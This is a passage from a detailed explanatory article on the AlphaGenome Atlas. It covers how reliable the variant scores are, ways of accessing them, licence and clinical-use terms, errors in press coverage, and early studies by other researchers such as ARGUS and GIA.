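AlphaGenome can still be useful as a first filter, because its high scores are more reliable than its low ones. Among GTEx variants with scores beyond the 99th percentile for common variants, predicted and measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.50 for all the variants. A researcher who can test only 50 variants can reasonably start with the highest scores, but a low score is a poor reason to rule a variant out, especially one far from any gene.

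Salomon and colleagues used Enformer, an older model, to choose many of their rare variants. This raised by a factor of 1.7 the odds of finding a variant with an effect, but most of the chosen variants still had none.

Researchers can reduce the distance problem by ranking variants separately at different distances from a gene, for example by keeping the top 1% in promoters and the top 1% in distant enhancers. The July preprint proposes a public table of the normal spread of scores for each place, distance and modality. The Atlas already contains the necessary scores, so nobody would have to run the model again. The benefit is uncertain, because adjusting for each element's own spread raised the preprint's auROC only from 0.56 to 0.59, which could be due to chance.

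Statistical tests that combine many variants are less sensitive to errors in individual predictions. Avsec told Scientific American that the Atlas may be especially useful for questions involving more than one variant. These tests also use measurements from people, whose genomes contain all the differences that the Atlas leaves out. Interactions between variants are a smaller concern here, because two rare variants seldom occur in the same enhancer in the same person. But these tests can't recover the active variants in a distant enhancer if a cutoff has already removed them.

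Retraining could bring larger gains. In the neuron experiment, extra training raised the auROC from less than 0.6 to 0.78, even though AlphaGenome's encoder stayed fixed. The encoder must already extract much of the relevant information from the DNA, but the standard tracks don't fully reflect it. Some of the gain probably comes from learning patterns specific to this assay, since the training and test variants came from the same experiment. Training on enhancers edited in their natural place in the genome would be more valuable for the Atlas, but there are far fewer of those measurements, particularly for enhancers more than 100,000 letters from their genes.

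## How to look up a variant, and who may use the data

The simplest way to use the Atlas is through a free website that requires no programming. To identify an SNV, a researcher needs its chromosome, its position in hg38, the reference letter and the alternative letter. For example, Switzerland Omics writes one variant from the Atlas paper as chr9:128225994:G>A. This variant is in *DNM1* and seems to be the one from the epilepsy case, so that case illustrates what a lookup can reveal.

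### Looking up the *DNM1* variant

The variant's AVI rank is the first thing to check. A high rank would justify a closer look but wouldn't show what to look for.

The feature attributions help identify which predictions matter most. In the epilepsy case, splicing accounted for 69% of the score, so the researcher would focus on the splicing predictions. If accessibility had contributed most, the researcher would look for a disrupted binding site.

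The user can then check the effect scores for individual tissues. *DNM1* is active mainly in neurons, so a predicted splicing change in brain tissue would fit a patient with epilepsy. The scores can also help the user choose which tissue to test.

The last step is to check whether the variant falls inside one of the Atlas's motifs. This is most useful for a variant that changes gene activity. For a splicing variant like this one, the location of the false splice site matters more. The researcher can find it by running AlphaGenome on the variant. The predictions should show a new splice site about 40 letters before the brain-specific exon.

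### The API and the Antigravity skill

A researcher with hundreds of variants can request their scores with a short Python program, using the AlphaGenome API, rather than enter them one at a time. The API can also run the model on variants that the Atlas lacks. Users need a personal access key. Google DeepMind provides tutorials and software for plotting the predictions.

The third route is a skill for Google Antigravity, the company's platform for AI agents. The skill is a set of instructions that an agent can load to query the Atlas, which lets users ask questions in ordinary language. An agent can misinterpret correct scores, so it is worth checking the numbers behind its answer.

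### Bulk files

Laboratories that process whole genomes can download three files and search them on their own computers. The sizes below come from Switzerland Omics, and the download times assume a connection of 100 megabits per second:

| Data | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Combined splicing scores | 20.6 GB | 27 minutes |
| AVI scores, raw and as ranks | 88.5 GB | 2 hours |
| AVI feature attributions | 283.9 GB | 6 hours |
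| The full Atlas, for comparison | About 1 petabyte | 2.5 years |

Most laboratories would start with the AVI scores. Sequencing software normally lists a person's variants in a VCF file, with one row for each variant. A program can look up each variant in the AVI file and add its score in a new column. This happens on the laboratory's own computers, so the laboratory doesn't have to send a patient's variants to an outside service.

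The splicing file serves much the same purpose as Illumina's SpliceAI table. The splicing file has roughly 2.3 bytes per SNV, enough for about one number, so it can't give separate scores for tissues such as the brain and liver.

All three files cover only SNVs and leave out the tissue-level scores for gene expression, accessibility and transcription factor binding. This is a drawback for studying distant enhancers, where accessibility and binding scores may be more informative than AVI.

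Few users need the full petabyte to fill these gaps. At about 110 kilobytes per variant, all the effect scores for a patient's 70,000 rare variants take up less than 8 gigabytes. A population study of 100 million variants would need only about 1% of the Atlas. People training a new prediction model are the most likely to want every score, but the API's terms prohibit this if the model is similar to AlphaGenome.

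### Terms for non-commercial users

The main rules are in Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), which predate the Atlas by more than a year. They cover the model's output and related information, which would include Atlas scores retrieved through the API. The terms for the website and the bulk files may differ, so they are worth checking separately.

Individuals, universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, and educational and government bodies may use the API for non-commercial purposes. Whether a use is allowed depends on both the organisation and the purpose:

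| Use | Allowed under the API terms? |
|---|---|
| A university group studies a disease gene | Yes |
| The same group does research on behalf of a drugmaker | No |
| A drugmaker's scientists do non-commercial research | No |
| A journalist at a commercial newspaper checks a variant for a story | Yes |
| A university group publishes scores in a scientific paper | Yes, with a notice of the terms |
| The group sends the same scores directly to a company | No |
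| A researcher trains a similar model on the scores | No |

The fifth and sixth rows could complicate joint projects between universities and companies. The academic partners may publish their results for everyone, including the company, but they may not share the scores with the company before publication.

Anyone who redistributes scores must include a clear notice of the terms and say what they have changed. They can add their own conditions but must keep Google DeepMind's restrictions on use, so a public database that copied the AVI scores would have to pass those restrictions on to its users.

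The ban on training similar models clearly rules out using the scores to build a copy of AlphaGenome. It may also rule out training a small model like AVI that combines AlphaGenome's scores with other evidence, depending on what "similar" means. Non-commercial users can, however, download AlphaGenome's weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* permit them to modify the model, subject to restrictions.

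Long-running projects also risk losing access, because the licence is revocable. A user who loses it for breaking the terms must delete all the scores and tell everyone who received them from the user, except scientific journals, to do the same. The API is free for now, but Google DeepMind may introduce fees with a month's notice.

### Clinical use

The API terms prohibit using AlphaGenome's output for clinical purposes or relying on it for medical advice. This prohibition also applies to non-profit hospitals, even though their researchers may be eligible to use the API. The Atlas announcement also warns that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for any clinical use.

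Diagnostic laboratories routinely use prediction programs as supporting evidence when they classify variants, but under Google DeepMind's terms they could not use a high AVI score this way. A research team could still use AVI to find a candidate variant and then test it in cells, as the researchers did for *DNM1*. The experiment, the patient's symptoms and the family's DNA could then support a diagnosis without the score.

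The boundary is less clear when a hospital uses AVI to choose which of a patient's variants to investigate. The hospital might regard this as research, but the result could affect the patient's care. The terms also forbid using the output to make decisions that affect people's well-being, in areas such as healthcare, so a hospital would be wise to ask Google DeepMind first.

### Access for companies

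Scientific American reports that drugmakers and other commercial users will have to license the Atlas. In September, Google DeepMind said commercial access would come to Google Cloud "soon". The company had not published a price at the time (The Next Web, 2026).

Companies can already get AlphaGenome's predictions, without waiting for the Atlas, by running the original model through Google Cloud. This may be enough for a drugmaker interested in one gene. Scoring all three possible SNVs at each of 100,000 positions would take one H100 processor at most three and a half days. But the company would still lack the AVI scores.

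The main change since September is the release of AlphaGenome 2 on 11 November. Non-commercial researchers can use it for free through the API, while commercial use is in a private preview. According to a post on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI developers, Google DeepMind will release the code and weights after a journal publishes the paper on the model. Like the first model, AlphaGenome 2 has not been validated for clinical use.

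Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* normally prohibit commercial use of products that are still in preview. AlphaGenome 2 is on a list of exceptions for customers of the company's enterprise platform. Another version of the list has the original AlphaGenome in the same place. Neither version includes the Atlas, so permission to use the models commercially does not imply permission to use the stored scores.

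The Next Web adds that European law treats free research access and commercial access differently. The EU's AI Act exempts AI that developers create and release solely for scientific research. However, the exemption depends on purpose, not on whether the user pays, so some research by companies might also qualify.

### Comparison with the AlphaFold Database

The AlphaFold Database has a much more permissive licence, CC BY 4.0. Anyone can use, adapt and share its protein structures if they credit the source. Companies, including drugmakers, can build products on them without asking or paying Google DeepMind.

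Scientific American notes this difference and adds that free access to the AlphaFold Database reportedly led to some recent shake-ups at Google DeepMind, including Demis Hassabis's move to Alphabet. Google DeepMind had already taken a step away from fully open releases in 2024, when it restricted its online server for AlphaFold 3, a newer protein model, to non-commercial use.

One argument for open access is that the Atlas depends heavily on public science. AlphaGenome was trained on collections such as ENCODE and GTEx, which governments largely paid for, and AVI was trained on gnomAD, which contains DNA data from hundreds of thousands of people. Another argument is that companies develop most new medicines, so restricting their access could delay treatments. A start-up working on a rare disease may not be able to afford a licence that a large drugmaker can.

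Open data is also easier to combine with other data and to check. A database with an open licence can include AlphaFold structures and offer them to universities and companies on the same terms. Company scientists need a licence even to test the Atlas's scores against their own experiments, although the results could help everyone judge how reliable the predictions are.

Fees from companies that profit from the data could help pay for an updated Atlas while keeping it free for academic researchers. Scoring every SNV would take up to 285 processor-years, or about 2.5 million hours, which would cost about $7.5 million at an illustrative rental price of $3 an hour. Storing a petabyte at two cents per gigabyte per month would add $20,000 a month. Google probably pays less for its own hardware, but these figures leave out staff and model development costs.

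These sums are small for a company of Google's size, so cost alone is not a strong reason to restrict access. A better argument is that the revenue could give Google a reason to keep investing in this kind of research. Whether that outweighs the lost commercial use depends largely on the price, because a high fee could leave many more companies using older scores than a low one would.

Limits on commercial use are also common among variant scores. CADD and SpliceAI are free for non-commercial users, but companies need a licence. The Atlas's terms are therefore less unusual in genetics than they seem when compared with those of the AlphaFold Database.

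### AVI in Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor

EMBL-EBI, the European institute that runs Ensembl, plans to add AVI to its Variant Effect Predictor (VEP), which many laboratories already use. They could then see the AVI score in the same table as their other VEP results.

The integration would also make it easier to notice when two kinds of evidence conflict. For example, VEP might classify a variant as silent while its AVI score is in the top 0.1% of the genome, which would be a reason to check the splicing scores. But when VEP reports a new stop signal, a high AVI score isn't independent confirmation, because AVI uses VEP's stop-signal annotation as an input.

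Companies use VEP too, so the licence could affect how EMBL-EBI adds the score. VEP already works with other restricted data through plugins, small add-ons that read a file the user downloads separately. A plugin for AVI would let academic laboratories add the score to their results while companies got the file under a commercial licence.

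## Reception and first uses by other researchers

Most launch-day reports stressed the Atlas's size and convenience. Kahn, whose report in Fortune was the fullest, emphasised that researchers no longer had to run the model on one variant at a time. He quoted Pushmeet Kohli, who leads Google DeepMind's AI for science team, on what the Human Genome Project had left unfinished in 2003: "we bought the book", but "we did not understand how to read it". Nature's news service also covered the release.

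Kohli told reporters that any researcher could now, for the first time, access a comprehensive map of human genetic variation through a browser. That is fair if it means predictions for regulatory DNA in hundreds of tissues, but it is too broad as a general claim because CADD had ranked all 9 billion SNVs for years.

### Headlines and errors

The headlines were mostly careful. Kahn's refers to "AI-powered predictions". Scientific American wrote that the Atlas "could transform our understanding of genetic diseases", and The Next Web's *Google's map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (2026) also uses "could". The Atlas team measured neither outcome. Its evidence on rare disease comes from a ranking test on solved cases and one patient's variant, which gives little indication of how quickly doctors will reach a diagnosis.

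SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s AlphaGenome Atlas maps all 9 billion possible human DNA changes* (2026) claims more in its headline than in its text, which says that AlphaGenome "predicts" the consequences of these changes. Someone who read only the headline could think the consequences had been measured.

The articles themselves contained larger mistakes. Scientific American wrote that AlphaMissense handles coding DNA and the Atlas "covers everything else", but the Atlas covers SNVs in both coding and noncoding DNA. The Next Web merged two studies, writing that Hawkes's work on British data had produced a result that an American institute then checked in the laboratory. The Broad Institute tested the *DNM1* variant, which came from a patient with epilepsy and was unrelated to Hawkes's UK Biobank study. Google DeepMind reports no laboratory tests of Hawkes's variants, so the error makes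 the population study look better supported than it is.

A collaborator's account, the University of Exeter's *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas*, also overstated what the score means by claiming that variants with higher scores are more likely to cause disease. This may be true on average, but AVI ranks variants by how closely they resemble rare ones, and a high-ranking variant can be harmless to someone who has a second, working copy of the gene.

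Two weeks after the release, Live Science published *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*, with a headline that also said experts advised caution. The article says that AlphaGenome predicts how DNA changes affect "the human experience", but the model predicts laboratory measurements, such as the amount of RNA made from a gene, not a person's traits or health.

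### Collaborators and outside scientists

Many of the scientists who praised the Atlas had worked on it. Google DeepMind lists 44 contributors, along with eight partner institutions, and separately thanks several dozen people for technical support and feedback. The table shows where the scientists in the coverage stand:

| Scientist | Institution | Connection to the Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Gareth Hawkes | University of Exeter | Contributor |
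| Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria | Broad Institute | Contributors |
| Julia Zeitlinger, Melanie Weilert | Stowers Institute | Contributors |
| Greg Findlay | Francis Crick Institute | Thanked for support or feedback |
| Ewan Birney | EMBL-EBI | On neither list, but his institute plans to add AVI to its own software |
| Jonathan Sebat | University of California, San Diego | On neither list |

The other partner institutions are Harvard University, the University of Kansas Medical Center, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, Boston Children's Hospital and the Center for Genomic Medicine at Massachusetts General Hospital.

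Findlay told Live Science that the Atlas "looks like a great resource". Live Science described him as not involved, although Google DeepMind thanks him for feedback. That is a much weaker tie than writing the paper, but he isn't entirely an outsider.

Sebat is the only scientist quoted by Kahn or Scientific American with no apparent connection to the project. He welcomed the convenience of looking results up instead of computing them, but did not say how accurate he expected them to be. Birney also focused on access, saying that such tools are most valuable when they are open and connected to other data. That view is somewhat at odds with a licence that excludes companies.

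Outside scientists were more willing to judge accuracy in January, when the paper on AlphaGenome itself appeared. Their comments still apply because the Atlas contains the same model's predictions. Peter Koo of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called the model "an engineering marvel" in The New York Times (2026). Mark Gerstein of Yale said it was no AlphaFold, but that he would probably use it. Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist, saw "no value" in such programs at present. The *PLA2G7* result has since made Salzberg's view harder to defend, although AVI's conservation inputs may partly explain that result.

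Ben Lehner's team at the Wellcome Sanger Institute had tested the model in more than half a million experiments, according to eWEEK's *Google DeepMind AI Model Reads DNA’s Recipe for Life*. Lehner found that it performed very well but was "far from perfect". He said it was weaker at predicting how DNA controls genes more than 100,000 letters away, and later tests found the same weakness.

### A proposed test on uncharacterised variants

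Switzerland Omics published the most detailed outside assessment of the Atlas a day after the release. Its author, a statistical geneticist who has worked with rare-variant tests for almost a decade, likes Hawkes's analysis but doubts that the laboratory evidence is broad enough for a catalogue of this size. The *DNM1* experiment, for example, measured only splicing, and the 796 variants it tested were all in one short stretch of one gene.

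The author therefore proposes a prospective test, in which researchers choose the variants and record the predictions before measuring anything. They would start with uncharacterised variants of uncertain significance, covering several predicted mechanisms, such as changes in splicing, gene expression, chromatin accessibility and transcription factor binding. Choosing the variants in advance stops researchers from reporting only the successful predictions.

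They would then commit to the predictions before seeing the results. The Atlas's scores have been public since September, but each variant has about 15,000 effect scores, so someone who already knew the experimental result could probably find a track that matched it. The plan would have to specify the measurement and cell type for each variant, and how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

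Next, the researchers would introduce the variants into suitable cells, organoids or, where justified, living animals, and measure the same quantity that AlphaGenome had predicted. For instance, if AlphaGenome predicts that a transcription factor binds less strongly, they would have to measure binding, because a drop in the gene's RNA could have another cause.

The last step is to compare the direction, the size and the biological context of each effect. In this invented example, AlphaGenome predicts that each of three variants halves a gene's RNA in macrophages and has no effect in neurons:

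| Variant | Measured change in macrophages | Measured change in neurons | What the prediction got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −45% | 0% | Direction, size and cell type |
| B | −10% | 0% | Direction and cell type |
| C | −45% | −45% | Direction and size |

A test that checked only the direction of the effect in macrophages would count all three as successes. Size will probably be the hardest thing for AlphaGenome to predict. When Avsec and colleagues compared only the sizes of predicted and measured effects on gene expression, the rank correlation was 0.10.

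The test would also need many variants. If AlphaGenome predicted the direction correctly for 80 out of 100, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. With 25 variants for each of four mechanisms, the margin for each mechanism would be about 16 points, too wide to tell whether the model predicts effects on splicing better than effects on transcription factor binding. Using around 400 variants, 100 per mechanism, would reduce each margin to about 8 points. Some variants should have predictions near zero so that the test can measure how many active variants AlphaGenome misses.

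Switzerland Omics concedes that such a test would be demanding for an ordinary computational laboratory, but considers it reasonable for Google DeepMind, the Broad Institute and their partners. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published one.

### ARGUS and a colorectal cancer variant

Dutta and colleagues were among the first outside researchers to report results from the Atlas. They built ARGUS, an AI system that investigates whether a variant changes the binding of a transcription factor. ARGUS starts with a prediction from its own models, then searches databases of binding experiments, motifs and regulatory elements for evidence. A language model can choose which database to search next and write the report, but ARGUS interprets the evidence using fixed rules. The team divided the work this way after a language model in an early prototype wrote that a variant strengthened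 a factor's binding, although the underlying numbers showed that the factor hardly bound either allele.

They tried ARGUS on rs6983267, the G-to-T variant on chromosome 8 associated with colorectal and other cancers, and looked up the same variant in the Atlas for comparison:

| Transcription factor | ARGUS's own model | Binding experiments | Largest change in the Atlas | ARGUS's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
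| FOXA1 | No difference | Stronger binding to G | 0.463 | The experiments contradict the model |
| KLF6 | Stronger binding to T | None for this variant | 0.240 | Undecided |
| SP1 | No difference | None for this variant | 0.206 | Undecided |
| RAD21 | No difference | No significant difference | 0.107 | Undecided |

For FOXA1, the Atlas did better than ARGUS's own model, which had predicted nearly certain binding to both alleles and so could not show a difference between them. For KLF6, the Atlas predicted weaker binding to T, which agreed with the motif database but not with ARGUS's model.

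The agreement on FOXA1 is modest evidence for the Atlas. A random choice among four factors would be right a quarter of the time, and Dutta and colleagues give only the size of the FOXA1 change, not its direction. AlphaGenome was also trained on public binding experiments, some of which may be in the database that ARGUS searched. The team did not use the Atlas in ARGUS's verdicts but plans to add the Atlas's predictions for individual factors as another source.

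Dutta and colleagues call the variant's AVI score of 0.570 a high predicted impact. They don't name the scale, but it is almost certainly the raw score, because the same number as a PHRED rank would be very low. But a raw score of 0.570 isn't obviously high either:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.570)) ≈ 64%

This means that AVI gives the variant a 64% probability of belonging to the rare group in its artificially balanced training data. The team would have to report the variant's rank, which is in the same file, to show whether that probability is unusual. The variant is common, so its training label under the Atlas team's rule would be "proxy neutral".

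### GIA and the ageing clocks

Epigenetic clocks estimate a person's age, or how fast they are ageing, from methylation, a chemical modification of DNA whose pattern changes with age. Lim (2026), in *GIA*, asked how much inherited variants influence the sites these clocks use. A variant that raises methylation at such a site from birth could make its carriers seem older than they are.

Lim collected 3,837 sites from 13 published clocks and searched a large blood database for variants associated with methylation at each one. For 3,762 of the sites, he chose a comparison site that no clock used, usually on the same chromosome and in a similar type of sequence. The database had at least one associated variant for 62.7% of the clock sites and 39.6% of the comparison sites. Of the 16 sites shared by five or more clocks, 15 had an associated variant, compared with 4 of their comparison sites.

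Part of this difference could arise because Lim did not match the sites for how much their methylation varies between people. A site where methylation hardly varies is of little use to a clock and is also unlikely to show an association with any variant.

He then used AlphaGenome to compare the variants most strongly associated with 15 of the widely shared sites with 15 similar variants from the comparison group. None of the ten summaries of predicted effects in blood differed significantly after correction for multiple tests, though a comparison this small could detect only a large difference. The quantile scores were little help in ranking the 15 variants because all of them scored at least 0.95 in some RNA-seq track. A variant scored in many tracks has many chances to reach an extreme value, so Lim used the raw scores for accessibility and transcription factor binding instead.

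An A-to-G variant in the gene *FHL2*, called rs10190186, stood out. AlphaGenome predicts that it triples DNA accessibility in one type of blood-forming cell, doubles it in a type of immune cell and raises *FHL2* RNA by about a third. The G version is also associated with higher methylation at two nearby clock sites, where methylation increases with age. The predictions don't explain this association, because the first AlphaGenome model does not predict methylation and more accessible DNA usually has less of it. Lim presents the variant as a candidate for further study and did not test whether it changes anyone's estimated age.

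Lim cites the Atlas but ran AlphaGenome himself, so *GIA* isn't strictly a use of the Atlas. It does show what researchers might do with the stored scores.

### Other studies up to December

Several papers from November 2026 also used AlphaGenome without any sign of using the Atlas. *Targeted antisense oligonucleotide mediated exon skipping therapies for a recurrent CEP290 mutation* examined a T-to-G change eight letters before an exon. It used the API to predict RNA and splicing along the gene for each allele, in tissues including the kidney and the eye. The Atlas could not have replaced this step because it stores summary scores, not the full predictions. *The shared genetic architecture of the TDP‐43 spectrum*, a study of dementia, used AlphaGenome's brain tracks to examine variants of a single gene, *TMEM106B*.

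*A signal-processing cascade linking satellite heat exposure, genomic variation, and mortality risk* (2026) describes a case in which AlphaGenome may be unsuitable. The study scored 157 variants in genes that help cells survive heat, using both AlphaGenome and the motif of HSF1, the transcription factor that switches many of these genes on. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.08. The paper attributes this to AlphaGenome's training data, which came from cells at 37 °C, when HSF1 is inactive, and so could not show what happens when a variant destroys an HSF1 site. This is plausible, but the correlation would be just as low if the motif scores were mostly noise. Measuring the genes' activity in heated cells with and without the variants would distinguish between these explanations.

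Studies this small hardly need stored predictions, since AlphaGenome can score 157 variants in under three minutes on one H100 processor. The large studies that would benefit most from the Atlas are hard to complete and publish within three months.
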